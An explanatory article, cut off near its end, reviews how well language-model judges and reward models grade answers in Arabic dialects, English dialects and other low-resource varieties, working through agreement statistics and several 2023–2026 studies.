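# Can Language Models Reliably Grade Dialectal and Culturally Specific Answers?

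## How does a language model grade an answer, and how is the grader checked?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades, labels or compares answers, usually from other language models, according to instructions in a prompt. Developers rely on such judges to test chatbots and to choose between versions of a model, because the answers to most questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct wording, and human graders are slow and expensive. Most early evidence that judges grade well concerned English. Answers that are in a regional dialect or depend on local knowledge, such as the meaning of a proverb, are harder to grade.

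For *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) built 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arabic-speaking countries. Each has one version in the country's dialect and one in Modern Standard Arabic, the variety taught in schools and printed in newspapers. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model the start of a conversation and asked it to write the next line in a named country's dialect. GPT-5 then graded each line's quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. Hala-9B, a small model specialised in Arabic, scored 0.61. Yet GlotLID, a program that identifies languages and dialects from text, recognised the requested dialect in only 1.6% of Hala-9B's lines.

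GlotLID is a strict and imperfect check. Neighbouring dialects share much of their wording, and the program recognised the right country's dialect in only 45% of GPT-5's own lines. But a second experiment supports the same conclusion. When Hala-9B translated the standard conversations into dialect, its output averaged 0.06 on a scale of dialectness where 0 means pure Modern Standard Arabic. The human translations averaged 0.61. GPT-5 marked dialectal correctness separately this time, and gave Hala-9B 1.06 out of 5. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it looks as though GPT-5 could detect the missing dialect when it had to mark dialect separately, and that a single mark for quality hid the problem.

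### From matching strings to prompting a judge

The older way to grade text by computer is to compare it with a reference answer, a correct answer that somebody wrote beforehand. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts short runs of words that the two texts share. ROUGE does much the same for summaries, and chrF counts shared runs of characters. These measures work tolerably when good answers resemble one another. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered BLEU and ROUGE ineffective for open-ended questions, where two good answers may share almost no phrases.

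Dialect makes string matching worse because many dialects have no fixed spelling, and a matching program treats each unexpected spelling as an error. In the Arabic conversations of Al Kautsar and colleagues, the dialect half has fewer words in total than the standard half (168,289 against 175,515) but about 40% more distinct words, which the researchers suspect is due to the lack of a standard spelling. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the lack of a fixed spelling as one reason for using LLM judges to grade dialect translation. Another is that overlap with a reference cannot reliably show whether a text is in the requested dialect.

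LLM judges came into use in 2023, after the research group LMSYS released a chatbot, Vicuna, and needed to compare it with others. Human preference was the gold standard, but it was "notoriously slow and expensive to collect" (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023), so the group tried GPT-4 as the grader, and others copied the idea. Zheng and colleagues then tested it. They wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

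Developers still cite that figure to justify using judges. It comes from a 2023 model, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) points out that the evaluation was in English. It does not show how GPT-4, or any later model, grades a reply in Iraqi Arabic or Yorkshire English.

### What the judge receives and what it returns

In direct scoring, the judge receives a question and one answer, and returns a mark or a pass/fail verdict. The wording of the instruction strongly affects the result. *DialectLLM* (2026), a project on varieties of English, has a judge assess only vocabulary. The judge returns 1 if every word choice fits the target dialect or is neutral, 0 if one or more words belong to a conflicting dialect, and "not applicable" if nothing in the text varies between dialects. In *Jais 3*, the judge marks how natural a translation sounds in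 the target dialect. If the text is mostly Modern Standard Arabic, the dialect mark cannot exceed 2 and the overall mark cannot exceed 3. If the text is in some other dialect, the dialect mark cannot exceed 3. An answer in neutral vocabulary can therefore pass under the English rule, while the Arabic rule penalises an answer for staying in the standard variety, however fluent it is. Both instructions are sensible for their purposes, but the dialect scores they produce mean quite different things.

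Pairwise comparison gives the judge two answers to the same question and asks for the better one, usually allowing a tie. It suits small differences, which separate marks out of ten may miss. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. Comparing every pair among 6 models takes 15 comparisons per question, and among 20 models it takes 190. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute marks to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. In their own data, though, GPT-4's direct scores, once converted into wins and losses, matched people's votes about as often as its pairwise verdicts did.

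A rubric breaks the grade into criteria. In *The Hrunting of AI*, Li and de Wynter (2026) wrote one with six pass/fail criteria for answers in English dialects and West Frisian. The answer must (1) be in the right variety; (2) make sense, fit the culture (in its units of measurement, for instance) and include an explanation; (3) have correct computer code, if it contains any; (4) be grammatical; (5) not break off; and (6) follow the prompt completely. An answer that fails any one criterion fails overall, so an answer in flawless Geordie, the dialect of the Newcastle area, that breaks off mid-sentence gets the same final label as one in the wrong language.

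Other rubrics carry weights. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic write two sorts of criteria. Positive criteria list what any good answer must contain, and each adds points. Negative criteria describe errors that the native speaker found in one particular answer, and each subtracts points. The judge receives the question, the answer, and the criteria with their weights, but never the native speaker's verdicts. For each criterion it returns a verdict and a short written justification. The final score is

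score = 100 × (weights of the positive criteria passed + weights of the errors present) / (sum of all positive weights),

where the errors carry negative weights. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 10, 8 and 2 points, an answer satisfies only the first, and it contains one invented fact that costs 6. The score is 100 × (10 − 6) / 20 = 20%. A judge that overlooks the invented fact arrives at 50%. Missing one error has moved the grade by 30 points, and an answer with enough errors can finish below zero.

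The judge may also get a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to 6, and putting a reference solution in the prompt cut it to 3. GPT-4 had written the reference itself before seeing the answers. It could solve the problems alone, but the wrong working in the candidate answers had misled it. A model that does not know a village wedding custom cannot write its own reference for a question about it, so someone who knows the custom has to supply one.

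These formats can be freely combined. A related tool, the reward model, learns from human preferences to output a score directly, and is mostly used to train other models.

All language model graders share some general biases, the best known being position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were very similar, and then showed them to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1 in 24%. When the verdicts differed, it was mostly because the judge favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Direct scoring avoids the problem because the judge grades only one answer at a time.

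Language models also give longer answers too much credit. In the same study, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%.

A model's preference for its own output is harder to establish. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people gave them, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more, but the researchers thought they had too little data to tell whether the models favoured themselves. Later work, reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), found that judges do recognise and favour their own text, and linked the effect to how familiar the text is to the judge as well as to who wrote it. When GPT-5 scored Arabic dialect translations out of 5, it gave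 its own 4.53, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.19 and the human ones 3.86. Self-preference could explain why it ranked its own first, but not why it ranked Gemini's above the human translations. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the human versions kept traces of the standard text from which the translators worked, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Abdoli and colleagues avoid the problem by not letting a judge grade answers from any model made by the same company as the judge.

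### Dialect, standard variety, low-resource language and culture

A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own words, grammar and usage, and it is as regular as any other variety. Speakers of African American English, for example, use an unchanging "be" for habitual action, so "he be walking to school" means that he usually walks to school. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) includes this usage among its examples of a systematic, rule-governed grammar. A grader who reads the sentence as an incorrect form of "he is walking to school" misunderstands both its grammar and its meaning. Human graders have long made this kind of mistake. The same paper reports that American schools routinely assess children who speak African American English against mainstream norms, and that court reporters transcribe it far less accurately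 than their certification requires.

The standard variety is the one that schools teach and most published text uses. The line between it and dialect is partly political. Li and de Wynter note that linguists have no agreed definition of either term, that some speakers find "dialect" offensive, and that English has several standards, so a "pavement" in Britain is a "sidewalk" in America and a "footpath" in Australia. The line is clearer in Arabic in one respect, because Arabic speakers write in Modern Standard Arabic but almost none of them speak it at home. They pass on much of their everyday culture in the variety they speak.

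A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training models. Researchers often identify these languages using a 2020 classification by Joshi and colleagues, which sorts languages by how much labelled data exists for them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* counts classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. This category overlaps only partly with the one above. West Frisian is a small language with official status in the Netherlands and its own standard form. Cornish English is a variety of the best-documented language in the world but has very little text of its own.

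Knowing a language is also different from knowing a culture, and Abdoli and colleagues criticize current models for conflating the two. An answer can explain an Iraqi custom correctly in formal Standard Arabic, or describe an invented custom in fluent Baghdadi dialect. GPT-5's results in Al Kautsar and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the two abilities can differ. Given a dialect conversation and three possible replies, GPT-5 picked the culturally appropriate one 95% of the time. When it had to write the dialect itself, GlotLID matched fewer than half of its lines to the right country.

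The same split appears in grading. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language tutoring in ten African languages, compared GPT-5.2's marks with those of native speakers on 100 samples. The marks were closer on coherence and naturalness than on teaching value and linguistic accuracy. With only about ten samples per language, this pattern is suggestive at best.

### Measuring how well the judge matches people

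Researchers check a judge by having people grade the same answers and comparing the two sets of grades. How good the judge looks depends heavily on the measure used for the comparison.

Percentage agreement is the simplest:

A = (answers on which both graders give the same label) / (all answers).

Percent agreement includes some agreement by chance, and how much depends on the number of labels and how often each occurs. For example, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of comparisons excluding ties and 66% including them. Two people agreed with each other in 81% and 63%, respectively. Random voting would have produced 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

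Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. It compares the observed agreement A with the agreement E that one would expect if both graders handed out labels at random, each keeping to their own overall proportions:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

For pass/fail grading, E is the human's pass rate times the judge's pass rate, plus the human's fail rate times the judge's fail rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for several graders, but A becomes the average agreement over all pairs of graders, and E becomes the sum of the squared shares of each label in the pooled grades. Kappa can be high when the rubric is explicit. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, o4-mini reached a kappa of 0.87 with human graders across 1,712 gradings, and DeepSeek V3.1, the weakest of six judges, reached 0.77.

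Gwet's AC1 keeps the formula and changes E. With two labels,

E = 2q(1 − q),

where q is the average of the two graders' pass rates. With K labels, E is the sum of qₖ(1 − qₖ) over all labels, divided by K − 1. This expected agreement is greatest when the labels split evenly, and it shrinks towards zero as one label takes over. Kappa's moves in the opposite direction.

The difference matters when most answers pass. Suppose a native speaker and a judge each grade 100 dialect answers:

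| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Human fails | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 81 + 1 = 82 answers, so A = 0.82. For kappa, E = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives κ = 0. For AC1, q = 0.9 and E = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78.

The same table gives 82% raw agreement, a kappa of zero and an AC1 of 0.78. Kappa is zero because a judge that passed 90 answers at random would produce this table on average. Li and de Wynter prefer AC1 for their dialect data because it is less sensitive to lopsided labels and works with several graders, and they treat values above 0.8 as near-perfect agreement. By that standard the judge falls just short of near-perfect, even though it caught only one of the ten answers that the native speaker rejected. If the purpose of grading is to find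 bad dialect, that one in ten is the most important figure, which is a good reason to publish the whole table alongside any single coefficient.

Kappa and AC1 would have been equal if the labels had been balanced. If each grader passes 50 of 100 answers, with 41 passed by both and 41 failed by both, agreement is again 82%, and kappa and AC1 are both 0.64.

Real data can be more lopsided than the example. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated chatbot responses from English into five other languages and checked whether a judge's verdicts stayed the same. They used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance:

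α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

On requests in areas such as financial advice, Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly everything the same label, which accounts for most of the overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched only 80% of the time, but its alpha was higher, at 0.58. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, so the table reports no alpha for it. Alpha is calculated by dividing by the disagreement expected by chance, which is zero when the verdicts never vary. The researchers warn that alpha and kappa can also understate reliability when one label dominates, so they report raw overlap alongside them.

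That experiment compares a judge with itself. Repeatable marks are useful, but they can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

When the grades are marks on a scale, three other measures do most of the work. Correlation asks whether the judge's marks rise and fall with the human's. Spearman's version uses only the order: rank the n answers once by the human's marks and once by the judge's, take the difference d between the two ranks of each answer, and compute, if there are no ties,

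ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Mean absolute deviation gives the typical size of the judge's error, and signed error gives its direction. With hᵢ for the human's mark on answer i and jᵢ for the judge's,

mean absolute deviation = (1/n) Σ|jᵢ − hᵢ|

signed error = (1/n) Σ(jᵢ − hᵢ).

A positive signed error means that the judge is lenient. Here are five answers, marked out of ten by a native speaker and by two imaginary judges:

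| | Human | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Answer B | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Answer C | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Answer D | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Answer E | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Spearman's ρ | | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Mean absolute deviation | | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Signed error | | +2.0 | 0.0 |

Judge 1 ranks the answers correctly, so it identifies the best one, but it marks every answer two points too high. With a pass mark of 6, it passes four answers where the native speaker passes two. Correlation does not measure this error, because adding the same amount to every mark does not change their order. Judge 2's marks are right on average, but only one individual mark is correct. It passes the right number of answers, two, but one of them should have failed.

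Grok 4.3 resembled Judge 2 in the Egyptian and Iraqi data of Abdoli and colleagues. Its signed error was only +2.0 percentage points, compared with +6.1 for Claude Opus 4.7, but its mean absolute deviation was the largest of the five judges, at 13.0 points against Claude's 11.4. A correction might partly remove Claude's errors because they leaned in one direction, whereas Grok's were scattered. GPT-5.4 came closest to the native speakers, with a mean absolute deviation of 10.2 points and a signed error of −1.1. Only one native speaker graded each answer, so nobody knows how much of that 10.2-point deviation is the judge's error and how much is ordinary variation among human graders.

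Judges are often lenient in that study, but judges can also be too severe. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, the native speakers gave higher marks than GPT-5.2 on most dimensions.

In a third pattern, the judge's marks cluster around the middle of the scale, which a signed error near zero could conceal. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports this pattern for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Native speakers' average marks ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, and the LLM judges' from 1.89 to 2.89. The judges' marks correlated moderately with the native speakers' on grammar (ρ = 0.46) and less on coherence (0.33). On whether the text was correct Bashkir, the correlation (0.16) was too weak to distinguish from chance. On that criterion, the judges ranked GPT-2, a 2019 model, above the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while the native speakers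 ranked them the other way round.

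## Can a judge tell good dialect from bad?

Li and de Wynter tested five judges on four varieties of English: African American English, Yorkshire English, Geordie and Cornish English. They added West Frisian, a close relative of English, as a control. Among 74 papers on language models and dialects from 2024 and 2025, they found none on a British dialect, while more than half dealt with Arabic.

The researchers took 1,000 prompts from five public collections, covering chatbot requests, school mathematics, general instructions, cooking advice and programming. A language model rewrote the prompts for each variety, and people corrected the results. For example, a question about Italian accents became "'ow do folk perceive English spoken wi' an Italian accent?" in the Yorkshire set. GPT-5-mini (which the paper calls GPT-5), GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3 8B wrote answers. Three native speakers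 of each variety graded them under the six-part rubric, and the majority verdict on each criterion decided whether an answer was good. The same four models and a fifth, Phi-4, then acted as judges, with the rubric and five worked examples in the prompt.

Accuracy here is a judge's percentage agreement with the native speakers' majority label. F1 looks only at passes. It combines precision, the share of the judge's passes that are really good answers, with recall, the share of good answers that the judge passes:

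F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives the average over the five judges, in per cent. The last two columns show what an imaginary judge would score by passing every answer. The calculation is explained below.

| Variety | Human agreement (AC1) | Judges' accuracy | Judges' F1 | Accuracy if everything passes | F1 if everything passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.98 | 83.7 | 90.6 | 87–95 | 93–98 |
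| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 79.6 | 87.9 | 88–98 | 93–99 |
| Geordie | 0.67 | 59.7 | 70.8 | 55–82 | 71–90 |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 46–58 | 63–73 |
| Cornish English | 0.51 | 55.5 | 49.2 | 39–46 | 56–63 |

Across the four dialects, the judges did worst where people agreed least. Li and de Wynter consider this surprising, because even if three speakers often split two to one, there is still a majority label, and in theory a good judge should match it nearly every time.

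They attribute low agreement of both kinds to a dialect having few speakers. Models then have little text to learn from, and speakers agree less on how the dialect should be written, including how to spell it. They estimate more than 30 million speakers for African American English, at most 5.5 million for Yorkshire, about 800,000 for Geordie and between 100,000 and 570,000 for Cornish English. West Frisian, with about 470,000, is an exception. Its graders agreed less than the Geordie graders did, yet the judges were 17 points more accurate on it than on Geordie. The researchers suggest that more West Frisian is online because it has official status, and that a model can handle a distinct grammar more easily than the subtle differences between dialects of one language.

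### What a judge that passes everything would score

A simpler possible explanation is that the native speakers approved nearly all the answers in some varieties and fewer than half in others. If s is the share of answers they approved, a judge that passes every answer without reading it has an accuracy of s, a recall of 1 and a precision of s, so its F1 is 2s/(1 + s). At s = 0.95, its accuracy is 95% and its F1 is 97.

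Li and de Wynter report the share of good answers, s, for each model that wrote answers, but not for the answers that the judges graded. The per-model figures are not a safe substitute. In West Frisian they range from 7.2% for Qwen3 to 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.1, but the judges' scores in that language are mathematically possible only if at least 46% of the graded answers were good.

The judges' own scores narrow s down. Let A be a judge's accuracy and g the share of all answers that were good and that the judge passed. Its errors make up 1 − A of the answers, so

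F1 = 2g / (2g + 1 − A), and therefore g = F1 × (1 − A) / (2 × (1 − F1)).

The share of good answers, s, is g plus the share that the judge wrongly failed. Wrong fails could make up anywhere from none to all of the judge's errors, so s lies between g and g + (1 − A). GPT-4.1's scores for West Frisian (A = 0.785, F1 = 0.813) put s between 47% and 68%, and GPT-5-mini's put it between 37% and 58%. If all the judges graded the same answers, s must fall within every judge's limits. The table shows the ranges that meet this condition after allowing for rounding.

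In African American English and Yorkshire English, the average judge was less accurate than one that passes everything. Hardly any of the answers were in bad dialect, so high scores there are weak evidence that a judge recognises good dialect. The judges' main mistake was failing good answers. Claude Opus 4.1, at 74.7% accuracy on African American English, must have failed about a fifth or more of the answers that native speakers approved. Phi-4, at 62.1% on Yorkshire English, must have failed at least three in ten.

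GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 54.2% and an F1 of 0 on Cornish English. An F1 of 0 means that the judge never passed a good answer, so all of its accuracy came from failing bad ones. Li and de Wynter inspected its output and found no technical failure, only "a consistently wrong answer". The simplest reading is that it marked every answer as bad, in which case 54.2% of the answers were bad and 45.8% were good.

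On that reading, a judge that passed every answer would get an F1 of 62.8 in Cornish English. None of the five judges beat that, though Phi-4 came close with 62.7. A judge that failed every answer would be 54.2% accurate, and only Claude Opus 4.1, at 60.5%, was clearly better. Opus passed about 67% of the good answers and 45% of the bad ones, while Phi-4 passed 84% and 72%. These grades show a little skill, but nowhere near enough to rely on for a single answer. The average F1 of 49.2 exaggerates the difference between Cornish and Geordie because it includes GPT-5-mini's zero. The other four judges averaged 61.5.

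West Frisian is the only one of the five where the judges as a group clearly beat a fixed answer. Opus passed at least three-quarters of the good answers and at most three in ten of the bad ones. Perhaps the faults were easier to see, since graders of West Frisian complained 1,023 times about grammar and 216 times about answers in the wrong language, such as Dutch. But Cornish graders made a similar complaint 212 times about answers in Cornish, a Celtic language quite unlike English, and the judges still did poorly there.

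A judge that passed every answer without reading it would reproduce much of the link between human agreement and judge performance. Its AC1 with the majority would be 0.95 where 95% of answers are good, 0.43 where 61% are, and 0.10 where 46% are. Qwen3's actual AC1, on a subset of 203 answers, was 0.81 for Yorkshire, 0.41 for Geordie and 0.15 for Cornish. People also agree more easily when almost every answer is acceptable, so the share of good answers could explain both human agreement and judge performance. Li and de Wynter's explanation may still be correct, but four dialects whose shares of good answers differ this much are not enough to separate it from this simpler one.

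Disagreement among the human graders probably does not fully explain the judges' low score either. If each Cornish grader independently mislabeled one answer in seven, two graders would agree on about 76% of answers, which corresponds to an AC1 of 0.51 if the labels split evenly. A fourth grader of the same kind would match the majority about 82% of the time. This model is crude because real disagreements cluster on hard answers, and it assumes that the published 0.51 describes the final labels. Even so, the judges' 55.5% is far below 82%.

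### Where the judges and native speakers part ways

The overall label mixes dialect with other things, such as whether code is correct. A quarter of the prompts were programming tasks, and the judges did worst on these, with an F1 about 7 points below their average.

Li and de Wynter also had the judges grade one criterion at a time, which comes closer to the question of dialect. Averaged over judges and varieties, AC1 with the native speakers was:

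| Criterion | AC1 |
|---|---|
| The answer does not break off | 0.93 |
| The content or code is correct | 0.78 |
| It follows the prompt completely | 0.74 |
| It is in the right variety | 0.66 |
| It is grammatical | 0.65 |

The two weakest results, for variety and grammar, depend most on knowing the dialect. Lopsided labels may again explain part of the contrast, as few answers are likely to break off. But these two results also differed most between judges and varieties, so an average of 0.66 includes some much poorer grading.

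Changing the prompt usually made little difference. The researchers tried asking for the label alone, for a label with reasons, and for a verdict on every criterion before the label, and they gave the judges zero, five or twenty examples. Asking for reasons did raise Phi-4's accuracy in Yorkshire English by about 25 points, but only to about 87%, roughly what it would score by passing every answer. Judging each criterion in a separate call and combining the verdicts usually made the final label worse, because one wrong fail out of six is enough to fail the answer.

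### Authentic Moroccan, broken Moroccan

In one Arabic study, people and a judge marked dialect and general quality separately, on a scale rather than as pass or fail. Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, tried to make two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, write in dialect without retraining them. In their more successful method, vector steering, they measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between dialect sentences and the same sentences in Modern Standard Arabic, then added that difference to the model's activity while it wrote the beginning of its answer. In a second method, neuron steering, they amplified a small set of units associated with the dialect.

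Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers from 1 to 5 on dialect authenticity, coherence, fluency and formality, where a high formality score means the text is close to Modern Standard Arabic. Two people per dialect graded answers on the same scales, without knowing which model had written them. They covered Egyptian, Moroccan, Saudi and Syrian Arabic, with 300 answers for each combination of dialect, model and method (including no steering), or 7,200 in all.

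Vector steering had this effect on Fanar's Moroccan Arabic:

| | People, before | People, after | Judge, before | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect authenticity | 1.46 | 3.26 | 1.07 | 3.90 |
| Coherence | 3.70 | 2.53 | 3.89 | 4.07 |
| Fluency | 3.86 | 2.18 | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Average of the three | 3.01 | 2.66 | 2.94 | 4.06 |

Both the human raters and the judge, Gemini, detected that Fanar had moved from standard Arabic towards Moroccan. The human raters also noticed that the Moroccan was bad, and their fluency scores fell by 1.7 points on a five-point scale. The judge's fluency scores, derived from its published averages, rose. A developer who had only Gemini's grades would have adopted the change as a large improvement. An automatic dialect identifier would have led to the same decision, since its score for Fanar's Moroccan rose from 0.03 to 0.41.

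The same thing happened with Fanar's Egyptian. People lowered their scores for fluency from 4.81 to 4.28 and for coherence from 4.65 to 3.87, while the judge raised both. The disagreement is less visible in the averages because people's authenticity scores rose enough to lift their average along with the judge's.

One possible reason is that a strong impression of dialect influences the judge's other scores, but that can't fully explain the result, because the judge also made the opposite mistake. After neuron steering, people rated ALLaM's Egyptian more coherent (4.26, up from 3.72), while the judge rated it less coherent (3.92, down from 4.41). Across the eight model-dialect pairs and two steering methods, people and the judge agreed on the direction of 12 of the 16 changes in average score. Two of the four disagreements involved human averages that barely moved, and the other two were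 substantial.

Agreement on individual answers follows the same division. Elozeiri and colleagues used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences between marks more than small ones:

| | Judge and people | One person and another |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect authenticity | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Formality | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Coherence | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Fluency | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The judge graded authenticity about as well as a second native grader. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because its marks were compared with the average of two people's marks, which is steadier than one person's. Much of the data was also fairly easy to grade, because unsteered Fanar answered almost entirely in standard Arabic, and telling standard Arabic from Egyptian takes less knowledge than telling natural Egyptian from awkward Egyptian.

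The fluency result is more worrying. Two people agreed on fluency moderately well, so differences in taste don't fully explain the judge's low figure. According to the paper's appendix, the judge was within one point of the people on 85% of answers. But people mostly award fours and fives on the five-point scale, so a judge could do that by giving nearly every answer a four. The appendix calls the judge "a reliable proxy for human assessment", which seems fair for authenticity and formality but hard to defend for fluency. The paper concludes more cautiously that LLM judges have blind spots that only the human grading exposed.

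### The more favourable results

*Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025) provides what looks like the strongest evidence in favour of judges. Its dataset contains questions and answers about all 22 Arab countries, which 44 researchers from the region wrote by hand. GPT-4o, Command R+ and Qwen2.5-72B marked answers for correctness from 1 to 10 against a human-written reference answer, and at least three people also graded each answer in a subset. The judges' average marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the human marks. The human graders were fairly consistent with each other, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of how closely several graders' marks match) of 0.67.

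This is good evidence that those judges could tell correct Arabic answers from incorrect ones when they were given the right answer. The evidence is much weaker for dialect, because the correlation pools 92 samples in standard Arabic with only 80 in dialect, 20 each from Egypt, Morocco, Syria and Yemen. A judge could do well on the standard samples and poorly on the dialect ones, and still have a respectable overall correlation.

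Most of the "dialect" answers were probably not in dialect. When Alwajih and colleagues checked which variety the models used, none of the 12 models in their main comparison replied to dialect prompts in the same dialect more than about 11% of the time. They mostly replied in standard Arabic. So the judges needed to understand a dialect question, and perhaps a dialect reference, but they rarely had to assess dialect writing. The comparison with people didn't test that skill either, since it covered only correctness.

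Human graders and judges also seem to have scored the dialect answers differently. The judges often gave the larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than 7 out of 10 on dialect prompts. Human graders gave Claude 4.15 for Egypt, 4.65 for Syria, 4.28 for Yemen and 6.23 for Morocco. For Egypt, they scored three other models higher, including the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B at 4.26. The human averages come from 20 samples per country and the judges' from a larger set, so they are not directly comparable, but they do not look like scores with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers warn that judges "may misjudge culturally specific or dialectal content" and recommend keeping human graders.

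Translations are easier for LLM judges to assess because the source text fixes what the answer should mean. A 2026 study of nine Bengali dialects found that an LLM judge assessed the fidelity of translations better than string-matching metrics did, although string matching is a weak baseline for dialects without a fixed spelling. The finding also concerns whether the meaning survived, and a judge may get that right while misjudging how natural the dialect sounds.

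The Arabic conversations in Al Kautsar and colleagues' study provide better evidence that a judge can assess dialect itself. Like Hala-9B, Jais-7B received a low dialect mark from GPT-5. Its translations from standard Arabic scored 4.02 out of 5 for meaning but only 1.48 for dialect. On an automatic scale of dialectness, they scored 0.11, compared with 0.61 for the human translations.

GPT-5, acting as the judge, correctly rejected translations by Llama-3.1-8B that the automatic scale had rated fairly well. The translations were colloquial enough to score 0.51 for dialectness, not far below the human ones, but GPT-5 gave them only 1.16 for dialect and 1.66 for meaning. When the researchers read output from the multilingual models, including Llama, they found that it neither conveyed the correct meaning nor used the dialect they had asked for.

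But these were gross failures, and GPT-5's finer judgements were checked only lightly. Al Kautsar and colleagues compared a sample of its marks for meaning and fluency with manual marks and reported adequate agreement, with some non-negligible variation. They do not describe a similar check of its marks for dialect. Those marks ranked the good translations in the same order as its overall marks, with GPT-5's own first (4.65), then Gemini 2.5 Pro's (4.51), and the native speakers' last (4.26). Only other native speakers could confirm that order.

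## Does the same answer get a different mark in another dialect or language?

Researchers can also test a judge without human grades by putting the same answer into two language varieties, so that only the language changes, and comparing the marks. Sociolinguists were using this idea before language models existed, in matched-guise tests, where people listen to recordings in different dialects or languages and rate the speakers. A gap between the judge's two marks shows that the variety affects the result, but not which mark is right.

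It is hard to make two versions of an answer that differ only in language, because a translation can fix a mistake, add one, or read oddly, which changes the answer's quality too. Datta and Baitalik ran into this problem in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, which tested whether judges mark down hedged answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). A small pilot suggested a large penalty for hedging when the judge marked each answer alone. The penalty largely disappeared after they repaired the templates that generated the texts and added quality checks.

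### Reward models and African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, which the paper calls African American Language. Training a chatbot with a reward model that scores a dialect lower could make the chatbot avoid that dialect.

The researchers started from RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 items, and used two sets of rules to turn the prompts and answers into dialect. The first set changes the grammar. Three speakers of the dialect checked its ten rules and found each one's output acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. The second set respells words to match their pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but 3.01 for naturalness.

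A reward model is correct on an item if it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 models were correct less often on the dialect version than on the mainstream version. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one example, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied the number when the request was in mainstream English, but did the reverse when it was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

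Mire and colleagues also compared the two versions of the same answer directly. They report the gap as Cohen's d, which for paired scores is

d = (average difference between the two scores) / (standard deviation of the differences).

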